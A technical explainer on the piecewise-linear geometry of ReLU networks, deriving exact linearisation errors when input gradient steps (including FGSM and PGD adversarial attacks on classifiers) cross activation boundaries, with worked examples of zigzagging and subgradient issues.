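# Why gradient steps on the input of a ReLU network can cross activation regions and miss the descent direction

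## Activation regions and what the input gradient describes

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(u)=\max(0,u)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The graph of this function has two straight pieces, and the graph of a network built from such units is also made of flat pieces, often very many, that join without gaps. The input gradient is the derivative of a quantity the network computes with respect to the input. It gives the slope of only the piece that contains the current input. Many machine learning procedures move an input along this gradient, and a step can end on a different piece with a different slope.

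ReLUs entered deep networks around 2010 and became the most common activation function within a few years. Fang and Serra (2026) write in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* that ReLUs have since become less common in transformers and diffusion models, the architectures behind current generative AI, where smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU are popular. The account below holds exactly for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, since a convolution is multiplication by a structured matrix. In a transformer with ReLU units, it covers the feed-forward blocks but not the attention layers.

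### The network inside one region

Take a network with $L$ hidden layers and write $h_0=x$ for the input. Layer $l$ computes a list of numbers, the pre-activations

$$z_l = W_{l-1}h_{l-1}+b_{l-1},$$

from a matrix of weights $W_{l-1}$ and a vector of biases $b_{l-1}$, and then applies the ReLU to each of them, so that $h_l=\sigma(z_l)$. The output is $f(x)=W_Lh_L+b_L$. In a classifier it contains one score per class, and the highest score decides the answer.

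A unit is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive when it is negative. The activation pattern of an input specifies which units are active, and an activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. The boundary of a unit is the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is zero.

Each activation region is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded. First-layer pre-activations are affine functions of $x$, so fixing the sign of one confines $x$ to one side of a hyperplane. Once all first-layer signs are fixed, each ReLU in that layer either passes its pre-activation on or outputs zero, so $h_1$ is also affine in $x$. The second layer's pre-activations are then affine on this part of the input space, and the same argument applies to each layer through the last. An activation pattern in a network with $N$ hidden units therefore imposes $N$ linear inequalities on $x$,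 and its region is the set of their common solutions, if there are any.

The same argument yields the map itself. Let $D_l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of layer $l$ and a 0 for each inactive one. Within the region $h_l=D_lz_l$, and substitution gives $f(x)=Kx+c$. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, write out both parts:

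$$K=W_LD_LW_{L-1}D_{L-1}\cdots W_1D_1W_0,$$

$$c=b_L+\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\bigl(W_LD_L\cdots W_{k+1}D_{k+1}\bigr)b_k.$$

The weights stay the same everywhere. Only the zeros and ones in the $D$ matrices differ from region to region.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input $x$, two first-layer units $h_a=\max(0,x)$ and $h_b=\max(0,1-x)$, and one second-layer unit $h_c=\max(0,4h_a+2h_b-3)$. If $h_c$ is also the output, the real line splits as follows.

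| Inputs | Active units | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x<-1/2$ | b, c | $-2x-1$ | $-2$ |
| $-1/2<x<0$ | b | $0$ | $0$ |
| $0<x<1/2$ | a, b | $0$ | $0$ |
| $1/2<x<1$ | a, b, c | $2x-1$ | $2$ |
| $x>1$ | a, c | $4x-3$ | $4$ |

At $x=0.75$ all three units are active, and the matrix product is $4\cdot1+2\cdot(-1)=2$, as in the fourth row. At $x=0.25$ unit c is inactive, and its 0 makes the whole product, and so the gradient, zero, although the output starts to increase nearby, at $x=0.5$.

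With several inputs and outputs, we need an objective, a single number to raise or lower. For a classifier, a convenient objective is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of some rival class. The margin is $v\cdot f(x)$, where $v$ has a 1 for the correct class, a $-1$ for the rival and zeros elsewhere, so its input gradient is $K^{\top}v$. This vector is constant over the region, so the margin changes by exactly $(K^{\top}v)\cdot\delta$ between two inputs $x$ and $x+\delta$ in the same region. A curved objective, such as the loss functions common in training, bends a little even inside a region, but there it is still a known function of the affine map $Kx+c$.

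The linear prediction is the value the objective would have after a step if the current region's affine map held everywhere. The linearisation error is the true value minus this prediction, and it is zero for any step that stays inside the region. A unit with pre-activation $z(x)$ and pre-activation gradient $\nabla z(x)$ would switch at distance $|z(x)|/\|\nabla z(x)\|$ if its current affine form continued. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance to the nearest boundary, so any shorter step stays inside the region, whatever its direction. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses this formula to study how large regions are.

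### What changes at a boundary

The ReLU, $\max(0,u)$, is continuous everywhere, including at $u=0$. A composition of continuous functions is continuous, so a network's output never jumps at a boundary between activation regions, although its gradient usually does. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) calls the ReLU discontinuous, but only its derivative is.

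The size of the jump has a simple form. Suppose that $x$ crosses the boundary of one unit, with pre-activation $z$, and that every other unit keeps its state. Let $u$ be the vector of amounts by which the outputs change for each unit of activation that this ReLU passes on, which is the part of the matrix product downstream of it. The affine maps on the two sides then satisfy

$$f_{\text{active}}(x)-f_{\text{inactive}}(x)=u\,z(x).$$

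On the boundary, $z(x)=0$ and the two maps agree. Away from it, their difference is proportional to $z$. Differentiating gives $K_{\text{active}}-K_{\text{inactive}}=u\,(\nabla z)^{\top}$, so crossing the boundary changes the gradient of the margin by a multiple of $\nabla z$, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and leaves slopes along the boundary unchanged.

First-layer boundaries are flat hyperplanes that run through the entire input space. Deeper ones are flat only within each region that the earlier layers define, because the formula for a deeper pre-activation changes whenever an earlier unit switches. Another example from Serra and colleagues makes this concrete. With two inputs, let

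$$h_a=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\qquad h_b=\max(0,x_1+x_2-4),$$

and let a second-layer unit compute $4-h_a-3h_b$ before its ReLU. Its boundary is the set where $h_a+3h_b=4$. Where only a is active this is the line $x_2=x_1+4$. Where both are active it becomes $x_1+2x_2=8$, and where only b is active it becomes $x_1+x_2=16/3$. The three pieces join at $(0,4)$, which lies on the boundary of b, and at $(8/3,8/3)$, which lies on the boundary of a. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that this is general. Apart from a negligible set of exceptional networks, and provided that neighbouring regions have different affine maps, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. The bends reveal so much that the two researchers could use them to recover weights of an unknown network from its outputs alone.

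A unit's boundary can also have separate parts. In the table's one-input network, unit c switches at $x=-1/2$ and again at $x=1/2$, so a long enough step can take it from on to off and back on.

That network also shows why a change of pattern need not change the gradient. Unit a switches at $x=0$, but unit c is inactive on both sides and blocks its effect, so both patterns have the same affine map, which is zero. This can also happen on a larger scale when a whole layer of ReLUs outputs zero for some inputs, or by coincidence when neighbouring maps are equal. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define linear regions as the pieces that remain after removing only the points where the gradient jumps. There are never more linear regions than activation regions, and for most weights the two counts are close. Much of the literature uses the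 terms interchangeably, but the difference matters when measuring crossings, because a count of switched units includes some switches that leave the gradient unchanged.

### How many regions there are

With $N$ units there are $2^N$ conceivable patterns, so there are at most $2^N$ regions, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Most patterns usually correspond to no input because their inequalities contradict each other, although Yu and Gao treat this upper bound as the actual number of regions. For one hidden layer, the exact maximum comes from a classical result, published by Zaslavsky in 1975, that $n$ hyperplanes divide a space of $d$ dimensions into at most $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$ pieces. Five units on two inputs therefore give at most $1+5+10=16$ regions out of 32 patterns. Fang and Serra draw an example network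 of this size that has 12 regions within the unit square.

Depth raises the possible number steeply. Montúfar and colleagues build their example by folding. A group of $p$ units reads one input coordinate, and the sum of their activations with alternating signs is a zigzag that maps $p$ separate intervals onto the same interval from 0 to 1. Whatever the next layer computes on that interval then appears $p$ times in the original space, and a second folding multiplies the copies again. With $d$ inputs and $L$ layers of $n$ units each, where $n$ is a multiple of $d$, suitable weights produce at least

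$$(n/d)^{d(L-1)}\cdot\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

linear regions. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units this comes to about 34.7 million, whereas a single layer with the same 96 units can have at most 4,657. The advantage of depth is not universal. Serra and colleagues showed that when the input has at least as many dimensions as the network has units, one wide layer can attain more regions than several equal layers with the same total.

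These results are about weights chosen for the purpose. For ordinary weights, Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer regions. They proved that, in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of units times the length of the segment. Depth doesn't change the order of growth. A unit adds a boundary point only where its pre-activation crosses zero. To cross zero many times on a short segment, the pre-activation would have to rise and fall repeatedly, which requires steep slopes or very precise coordination between weights and biases. Random weights provide neither. The folding constructions have the coordination, but small changes to the weights can destroy it. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of one such network, most of its pieces disappeared.

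Hanin and Rolnick's paper on activation patterns extends the result from lines to volumes. If the number of units $N$ exceeds the input dimension $d$, the average number of activation regions per unit volume, in a sufficiently large cube, is at most $(TN)^{d}/d!$, where $T$ is a constant that depends on how large the gradients are and how tightly the biases cluster. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the corresponding estimate for the whole plane is $96^2/2=4{,}608$ regions, which is close to the single-layer maximum and more than seven thousand times smaller than the number folding produces with the same architecture. In their experiments, networks of this shape started with about 4,608 regions, and training them to memorise random labels for random points, a task that rewards complexity, raised the number by no more than a small constant factor. With images of handwritten digits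 as inputs, a 96-unit network had roughly 96 regions along a line through the input space, both before and after training.

The proof covers training only while gradients and biases stay well behaved. Hanin and Rolnick checked this condition by experiment but did not prove it, and their networks were small. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) noted that empirical work on linear regions had until then covered only small networks. The volume bound is also of little use for images. When the input has more dimensions than the network has units, as with 784 pixels and 96 units, the bound allows up to $2^N$ regions per unit volume, which is no restriction. The result about lines matters more for a gradient step, because a step is a line segment. The number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units, not exponentially, though this still means many boundaries in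 a network with millions of units.

### Moving the input while the weights stay fixed

Optimising over the input means choosing the $x$ that minimises or maximises an objective while the weights stay fixed. Yu and Gao list several uses: attacking image classifiers, finding an internal code from which a generative model reproduces a given picture, and choosing an action to which a reinforcement-learning network assigns a high value. Fang and Serra describe another, in which a trained network replaces an unknown cost or constraint in a planning problem.

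During training, by contrast, the data points stay fixed and the changing weights move the boundaries across them. Pérez-Corral and colleagues (February 2026) counted how many units switched between active and inactive from one weight update to the next, using a fixed set of validation samples, in 18 combinations of model and dataset. Relative to their respective peak rates, total switching was smaller than total weight movement in all but one combination. The ratio of weight movement to switching ranged from 0.71 to 12, with a mean of 3.85. This ratio compares cumulative change and doesn't measure when activation patterns settle or how many boundaries an input crosses when the input itself moves.

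The best-studied form of input optimisation is the search for adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that is close to a correctly classified input $x$ but that the classifier labels differently. Closeness is usually defined by a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$. Under a Euclidean limit, $x'$ must lie in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. Under a maximum-change limit, no coordinate (such as a pixel value) may change by more than $\varepsilon$, so the allowed inputs form a box. The number of activation regions in such a set depends on how many units can switch on or off inside it. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) bounds the range of each pre-activation over a ball, layer by layer. If only $C$ units can change sign there, the ball meets at most $2^C$ regions. If $C$ is zero,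 the network computes the same affine map throughout the ball, so that map determines whether the ball contains an adversarial example.

Yu and Gao name two gradient methods as the most popular for this search, and credit the first to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and the second to Madry and colleagues in 2017. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step. With the margin $m$ as the objective to lower, it computes the input gradient once and sets

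$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla m(x)\bigr),$$

so every coordinate moves by the full allowance in the direction that the gradient marks as downhill. The signs come from the maximum-change limit. For a linear function with gradient $g$ the largest possible decrease within the box is $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, and precisely this step attains it. If the whole box lay in one activation region, FGSM would find the lowest possible margin against the chosen rival class, and no cleverer attack could improve on it. Attackers often raise the classification loss instead of lowering a margin, in which case the minus sign becomes a plus.

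Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many shorter steps of length $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient before each:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla m(x_t))\bigr).$$

The projection $\Pi$ maps a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in the set. For a box, it clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. PGD computes each new gradient in the region that the previous step reached, so it can correct its course, unlike FGSM. But each step still relies on a single affine map, as in FGSM. Yu and Gao argue that the regions of deep networks are typically so small that even very short steps leave them and can end far from where the gradient pointed.

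## What goes wrong when one step crosses a boundary

Once a step switches a unit on or off, the objective can be higher or lower than the linear prediction, and the difference has an exact formula.

### The step length at which the first unit switches

Let $x$ be a point inside a region and let a step take it to $x+td$, where $d$ is the direction and $t$ the step size. For plain gradient descent $d=-\nabla f(x)$, and for a sign step $d=-\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(x))$. As long as no unit has switched, the pre-activation of unit $i$ changes at a constant rate:

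$$z_i(x+td)=z_i(x)+t\,\nabla z_i(x)\cdot d.$$

It reaches zero at

$$t_i=-\frac{z_i(x)}{\nabla z_i(x)\cdot d}.$$

A negative $t_i$ means that the unit is moving away from its boundary. The smallest positive $t_i$, written $t^*$, is the step size at which the first unit switches. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this calculation a ratio test. It finds the first boundary along the direction of travel, which is often further away than the nearest boundary in any direction.

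Hinz and van de Geer (2020), in *Deep ReLU Programming*, show that all the ratios together cost about as much as evaluating the network. Start with $\alpha_1=W_0x+b_0$ and $\beta_1=W_0d$, and continue through the layers with

$$\alpha_{l+1}=W_lD_l\alpha_l+b_l,\qquad \beta_{l+1}=W_lD_l\beta_l.$$

The entries of $\alpha_l$ are the current pre-activations of layer $l$, the entries of $\beta_l$ are their rates of change, and $t_i$ is minus the first divided by the second. (The recursion printed in the paper leaves out the biases $b_l$, which the calculation needs.)

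The resulting $t^*$ is exact for units in every layer, because they all follow their current formulas until the first switch. The larger ratios are provisional, because that switch may change the rates of deeper units, and a unit due to switch next may then not switch at all.

Tong and colleagues evaluate every pre-activation at the current point and again after a full gradient step, and use the difference as its rate of change along the step. This shortcut is correct for first-layer units but can fail for deeper ones, because the full step may itself cross boundaries. Consider the one-input network from the previous section, with $h_c=\max(0,4h_a+2h_b-3)$. At $x=0.75$ the slope is 2, so a full descent step ends at $-1.25$. The pre-activation of unit c rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over the step, so c appears to move away from its boundary, and unit a appears to switch first, at $t=0.375$. But c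 actually switches off at $t=0.125$, when the input passes 0.5, and comes back on before the step ends. Tong and colleagues only need a rough estimate of region size to choose a step length, so the error does little harm there, but the shortcut can't guarantee that a step stays inside its region.

### The error with one hidden layer

Take a network with a single hidden layer and one output,

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i a_i\max(0,z_i(x)),$$

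in which every $z_i$ is affine. Let a step end at $x'$. In the linear prediction $f_{\text{lin}}(x')$, every unit keeps its starting state. A unit that was active contributes $a_iz_i(x')$ to it, even if $z_i(x')$ has become negative, and a unit that was inactive contributes nothing. Comparing this with the true value unit by unit leaves three cases:

- If the unit has not switched, its true and predicted contributions are equal.
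- If it has switched off, its true contribution is 0 and its predicted contribution is $a_iz_i(x')$, with $z_i(x')<0$. The difference is $-a_iz_i(x')=a_i|z_i(x')|$.
- If it has switched on, its true contribution is $a_iz_i(x')$, with $z_i(x')>0$, and its predicted contribution is 0. The difference is again $a_i|z_i(x')|$.

Adding these up over the set $S$ of switched units gives the linearisation error:

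$$f(x')-f_{\text{lin}}(x')=\sum_{i\in S}a_i\,|z_i(x')|.$$

This formula uses the pre-activation after the step, so a unit that has only just crossed its boundary adds almost nothing, however large its pre-activation was at the start. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, derive the same residual for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. With their constant of 0.01, each switched unit adds 0.99 times what it would add with the ReLU.

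When minimising, a unit that switches on or off during the step makes the result worse than the linear prediction if its output weight $a_i$ is positive, and better if $a_i$ is negative. This is because $a_i\max(0,z_i)$ is convex for positive $a_i$, so its graph lies on or above any tangent, and concave for negative $a_i$, so its graph lies on or below. If all output weights are positive, the whole function is convex and no step can do better than its linear prediction.

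The rule is easy to interpret for an attack that lowers a classifier's margin, where a unit with positive weight is evidence for the correct class. Reducing that unit's pre-activation lowers the margin only until the unit switches off, but the linear prediction keeps falling after that. If the step switches on an inactive unit with positive weight, the unit raises the margin, an effect the gradient did not include. A unit with negative weight is evidence for the rival class, so switching it on lowers the margin, which the gradient also did not include.

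Gradient steps also have some tendency towards the harmful kind of crossing. Let $w_i$ be the gradient of $z_i$. A descent step of size $\eta$ changes the pre-activation of an active unit by

$$-\eta\Bigl(a_i\|w_i\|^2+\sum_{j\ne i}a_j\,w_i\cdot w_j\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the other active units. The unit's own term pushes it towards its boundary if $a_i$ is positive and away from it if $a_i$ is negative. The other units can outweigh this term, especially when there are many of them, and for an inactive unit the term is absent. But if nothing else intervenes, the active units that a descent step switches off are those with positive weights.

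A gradient step that crosses a boundary may do worse than predicted and still lower the objective. The linearisation at $x$ predicts a decrease of $\eta\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, and the objective rises only if the linearisation error exceeds this amount.

### A worked example

Consider the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=10\max(0,x_1)+10\max(0,-x_1)-\max(0,x_2+1)+1.$$

The first two terms add up to $10|x_1|$, a steep valley whose floor lies along $x_1=0$. Near that floor, the other terms add a gentle downward slope in the direction of increasing $x_2$. At the starting point $(0.05,0)$ the value is 0.5 and the gradient is $(10,-1)$, so a descent step of size $\eta$ ends at $(0.05-10\eta,\ \eta)$. By the ratio test, the first unit switches at $\eta=0.05/10=0.005$, and so does the second, which has the same boundary. The step moves away from the third unit's boundary.

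| Step size | End point | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | (0.01, 0.004) | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 0.005 | (0, 0.005) | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.01 | (−0.05, 0.01) | −0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | (−0.15, 0.02) | −1.52 | 1.48 |

The prediction is exact up to the boundary. At step size 0.02, which is past the boundary, the objective should have fallen by 2.02 to $-1.52$, but it has risen by 0.98 to $1.48$. The formula accounts for the whole gap of 3.0. The first unit has switched off, and its pre-activation of $-0.15$ contributes $10\cdot0.15=1.5$. The second has switched on, and its pre-activation of $0.15$ contributes the other 1.5.

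Along the path, the objective falls by 101 per unit of step size before the boundary and rises by 99 after it. The crossing reverses only the steep part of the gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The gentle slope along the valley still lowers the objective, but far too slowly to offset the increase.

A sign step of size 0.1 from the same point changes both coordinates by 0.1 and ends at $(-0.05,0.1)$. The prediction there is $0.5-0.1\cdot(10+1)=-0.6$, but the true value is 0.4. The error of 1.0 comes from two units with weight 10 and pre-activations of size 0.05. The step still lowers the objective, but by only 0.1 instead of the predicted 1.1. If neither coordinate may change by more than 0.1, the lowest value is $-0.1$, at $(0,0.1)$. The step misses this point because reaching it requires changing $x_1$ by only 0.05, while FGSM always uses the full 0.1.

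A crossing can also help. Let

$$g(x)=-x-10\max(0,x-0.1)$$

and start at $x=0$, where the slope is $-1$. A descent step of size 0.3 ends at $x=0.3$, with a predicted value of $-0.3$. On the way the unit switches on, and its pre-activation after the step is 0.2. Its weight is $-10$, so the error is $-2.0$ and the true value is $-2.3$. The gradient at zero pointed the right way and greatly understated the gain.

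Tong and colleagues search for the input that maximises a network's output. They observe that a gradient step into another region may find a better or a worse solution, so their algorithm records the best point found so far. In their two-input illustration, a run of steps zigzags between regions, and all but one improve the objective.

### What changes with depth

In a deeper network the error of one layer becomes part of the input to the next. Let $z'_l$ be the true pre-activations of layer $l$ after the step, and let $D'_l$ be the new matrix of ones and zeros. The true output of the layer is then

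$$D'_lz'_l=D_lz'_l+r_l,\qquad r_l=(D'_l-D_l)\,z'_l.$$

By the same three cases as before, $r_l$ contains $|z'_{l,i}|$ for each switched unit and zero for every other unit. Each $r_l$ reaches the output through the layers above it. Writing these layers with their starting states, and letting each one add its own $r$, gives an exact sum:

$$f(x')-f_{\text{lin}}(x')=\sum_{l=1}^{L}W_LD_LW_{L-1}D_{L-1}\cdots W_{l+1}D_{l+1}W_l\,r_l.$$

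Each switched unit thus contributes the size of its pre-activation after the step, multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to that unit's activation, evaluated in the starting region. For a unit in the last hidden layer, this derivative is its output weight, as in the one-layer formula.

For a unit in an earlier layer, the slope combines all the active paths from the unit to the output. Its sign can differ between starting regions, so the same unit can be harmful in one and helpful in another. If every path is blocked, the slope is zero and the unit's switch contributes nothing directly. But the switch may still change the pre-activation of a later inactive unit enough to turn it on, which adds that unit's own term to the sum. For the same reason, finding all the units that will have switched by the end of a long step requires the true activation pattern at the end point, because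 the starting formulas can't identify them all.

The one-input network makes the sum easy to check. It starts at $x=0.75$, where the output is 0.5 and the slope is 2.

| Step size | End point | Predicted | True | Error from a | Error from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, unit c switches off and on again during the step. Because it is active at both ends, it has no term of its own. Unit a has switched off, and its pre-activation of $-1.25$ and starting slope of 4 account for the entire error of 5.

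Diamzon and Venturi derive the layer-by-layer recursion behind this sum, but their final expression for the output error keeps only the residual of the last hidden layer. That expression would be zero for the step in the last row. The omission affects their suggestion that linearisation works best in deep networks. They base it on a plot in which the expression shrinks as layers are added, but the plot leaves out any error passed on by earlier layers.

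In another comparison, which doesn't depend on the expression, they added 100,000 random perturbations to the input of trained networks with 31 inputs and compared the spread of outputs with what linearisation predicts. With perturbations of up to 1.5 in each coordinate, the predicted correlations between outputs were within 0.05 of the sampled ones in the cases they tabulate, although the shapes of the distributions had begun to differ slightly. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) builds on this work and also reports that linearisation often gives accurate statistics for fairly large perturbations, even when units switch. Errors of opposite sign may partly cancel. However, these statistics are taken over many random perturbations, and a gradient step is a single perturbation in a direction chosen for its slope, so linearisation can be accurate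 on average and still have a large error for that step.

### How short a step has to be

Yu and Gao's claim that even very small steps can end far from where the gradient pointed cannot hold for every small step that starts inside a region. If the gradient is not zero, then for any step size $t$ up to $t^*$

$$f\bigl(x-t\nabla f(x)\bigr)=f(x)-t\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2,$$

which is lower than $f(x)$. A short enough step always descends. Yu and Gao give this guarantee themselves later in the same paper, for steps up to the nearest boundary along the gradient. Their claim therefore holds only for steps longer than the distance to that boundary, and "very small" has to mean small by ordinary standards but still large compared with the region. Whether typical steps are that long is a matter for measurement.

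They also call the step that ends at the boundary optimal. It is the longest step whose result the current affine map guarantees, but it is often not the best step. In the example of the helpful crossing, stopping at the boundary gives $-0.1$, while continuing to $x=0.3$ gives $-2.3$.

Nor does a step fail as soon as it passes the boundary. The output is continuous there, so the linearisation error starts from zero and grows as the step continues. (*Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training* (2026) proves the corresponding fact for training, where the weights move: the loss is continuous across activation boundaries.) Suppose that the objective falls at rate $s$ before the boundary and rises at rate $s'$ after it, with no further crossings. It is back at its starting value when the step size reaches

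$$t^*\Bigl(1+\frac{s}{s'}\Bigr).$$

In the worked example this is $0.005\cdot(1+101/99)\approx0.0101$, about twice the step size at the boundary. Every shorter step lowers the objective.

No single step size is safe from every starting point. If the worked example starts at $(c,0)$ instead, with $c$ positive and small, a gradient step of size $\eta$ raises the objective whenever $c$ is less than about $4.95\eta$. Even a step size of 0.0001 fails when $c$ is below about 0.0005. By contrast, if a function's gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved (Lipschitz continuity), every gradient step of size below $2/M$ descends, wherever it starts. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, point out that the gradient of a ReLU network lacks this property at very small scales. Two points on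 either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close and still have gradients that differ by a fixed amount.

The guarantee does not hold when the starting point is exactly on a boundary. An example is $-x+10\max(0,x)$ at $x=0$. Software usually takes the ReLU's derivative at zero to be zero, which gives a slope of $-1$ and a descent step to the right. The function rises in that direction at a rate of 9, so every step increases it, no matter how short. Yu and Gao describe a related failure, in which gradient descent at a boundary ignores the directions that would switch the unit on and so takes the worse of two routes. They argue that this happens often in large networks, because inputs end up near the boundaries of many units. However, at a point that is only near a boundary, the gradient is correct for that point's region, and the problem is again that the safe step may be extremely short.

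A bound from Bubeck and colleagues gives a test that needs no list of switched units. For any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, the error of a gradient step is at most the size of the predicted change multiplied by

$$\sup_{\delta}\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

where $\delta$ ranges over all displacements no longer than the step. For the step of size 0.02 in the worked example, the gradient changes from $(10,-1)$ to $(-10,-1)$. The bound is $2.02\cdot20/\sqrt{101}\approx4.02$, and the true error is 3.0. It is smaller than the bound because the first quarter of the step lies inside the starting region.

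If this supremum is less than 1, the error is smaller than the predicted decrease and the step descends, however many boundaries it crosses. One crossing that reverses a steep component of the gradient can prevent descent, even if a thousand that each change the gradient slightly would not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example of the helpful crossing, the slope changes from $-1$ to $-11$, a change ten times the size of the original slope, yet the step produces a far larger decrease than predicted.

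## What happens over many steps: zigzagging, stalling and the choice of step length

A later gradient step can make up for an earlier one that overshot, but it can also overshoot. In the steep valley of the last section's worked example, the next step heads back towards the valley floor, but goes too far because the gradient is as steep as before.

### Bouncing across a valley

The worked example is $f(x_1,x_2)=10|x_1|-x_2$ near the floor of its valley. The first step of size 0.02 ended at $(-0.15,\,0.02)$, where the gradient is $(-10,-1)$. The second step therefore adds 0.2 to $x_1$, returning it to 0.05, and the cycle repeats.

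| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

This pattern is called zigzagging. Every step crosses the same boundary, and the objective falls by 0.04 every two steps. The linear prediction is a fall of 2.02 per step, so the run makes about one per cent of the predicted progress, all of it along the floor.

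A shorter step reduces the bouncing but also slows progress. Suppose $x_2$ may not exceed 10, so that the lowest value is $-10$, at $(0,10)$. With step size 0.02, the run takes 500 steps to reach $x_2=10$ and then alternates between $-9.5$ and $-8.5$ forever. With step size 0.002, it ends at $-9.9$ after 5,000 steps. A step size of $1/k$ at step $k$ would bring it within about 0.01 of the optimum, but $x_2$ would not reach 10 until step 12,367.

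The sign steps of PGD behave differently. They change both coordinates by the same amount, so the steep slope across this valley no longer crowds out the gentle slope along it, and $x_2$ advances at full speed. This depends on the valley running parallel to an axis. Turn it by 45 degrees, with

$$f(x_1,x_2)=10|x_1-x_2|-x_1-x_2,$$

and the gradient is $(9,-11)$ on one side of the floor and $(-11,9)$ on the other. A sign step then lowers one coordinate and raises the other by the same amount, so $x_1+x_2$ never changes, whatever the step sizes. From $(0.05,0)$, steps of size 0.1 go to $(-0.05,0.1)$ and straight back. The objective falls without limit along the floor, and the signs of the gradient give no hint of it.

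### Subgradients

Two regions meet on the floor of the original valley, at $x_1=0$, and the gradient does not exist there. The one-sided gradients are $(10,-1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. A step of size $t$ against either one moves $x_1$ a distance $10t$ from the floor and raises $x_2$ by $t$, so the objective rises by $99t$. Increasing $x_2$ while staying on the floor would lower the objective.

Automatic differentiation, the procedure by which software computes gradients, still returns an answer here. With the usual convention that the ReLU has derivative zero at zero, both valley units drop out and the result is $(0,-1)$. Its negative is the best direction available, but only because of how the network happens to be written. Replace the two valley terms by

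$$20\max(0,x_1)-10\max(0,x_1+5)+50,$$

which has the same values for every $x_1$ above $-5$. The software now returns $(-10,-1)$ on the floor, and the step goes uphill. The answer need not even match a neighbouring region. The function $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ is just $x$, with slope 1 everywhere, but at $x=0$ the same convention gives a slope of 0.

Optimisation theory replaces the missing gradient by a set. For a convex function $f$, a vector $g$ is a subgradient at $x$ if

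$$f(x+z)\ge f(x)+g\cdot z\quad\text{for every }z.$$

Where the gradient exists, it is the only subgradient. On the valley floor, the subgradients are all vectors $(s,-1)$ with $s$ between $-10$ and $10$. A point is a minimum exactly when the zero vector is one of its subgradients. The zero vector is never a subgradient here, so the function has no minimum.

The negative of a subgradient is not always a descent direction. Along $(-s,1)$ the objective changes at the rate $10|s|-1$, which is negative only if $|s|<0.1$, one per cent of the interval for $s$. If the minimum-norm subgradient is not zero, its negative is the direction of steepest descent. In the example, the minimum-norm subgradient is $(0,-1)$.

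Most ReLU networks are not convex. For them the corresponding set, due to Clarke, contains all weighted averages of the gradients of the regions that meet at the point. It includes zero at every local minimum, but also at local maxima, such as the peak of $-|x|$. The set can also take a lot of computation to find, because up to $2^k$ regions may meet where $k$ units have pre-activation zero. A run that starts from a random point hardly ever lands exactly on a boundary, so gradient descent uses the gradient from only one side at a time. Bundle methods and gradient sampling address this by combining gradients from several nearby points. With many inputs, each of their steps takes much more computation than a gradient step, as Asl and Overton (2017) note in *Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search*.

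### Stalling while every step descends

Steepest descent can stall even with the best step length at every step, so overshooting is not the only problem. Philip Wolfe showed this in 1975 with a convex function that equals $5\sqrt{9x^2+16y^2}$ where $x\ge|y|$ and $9x+16|y|$ everywhere else. The function falls without limit as $x$ goes to minus infinity. But steepest descent with an exact line search, which moves to the lowest point along each gradient direction, makes a series of right-angled turns from $(2,1)$ and converges to $(0,0)$, as *A Quasi-Newton Approach to Nonsmooth Convex Optimization Problems in Machine Learning* (2008) illustrates.

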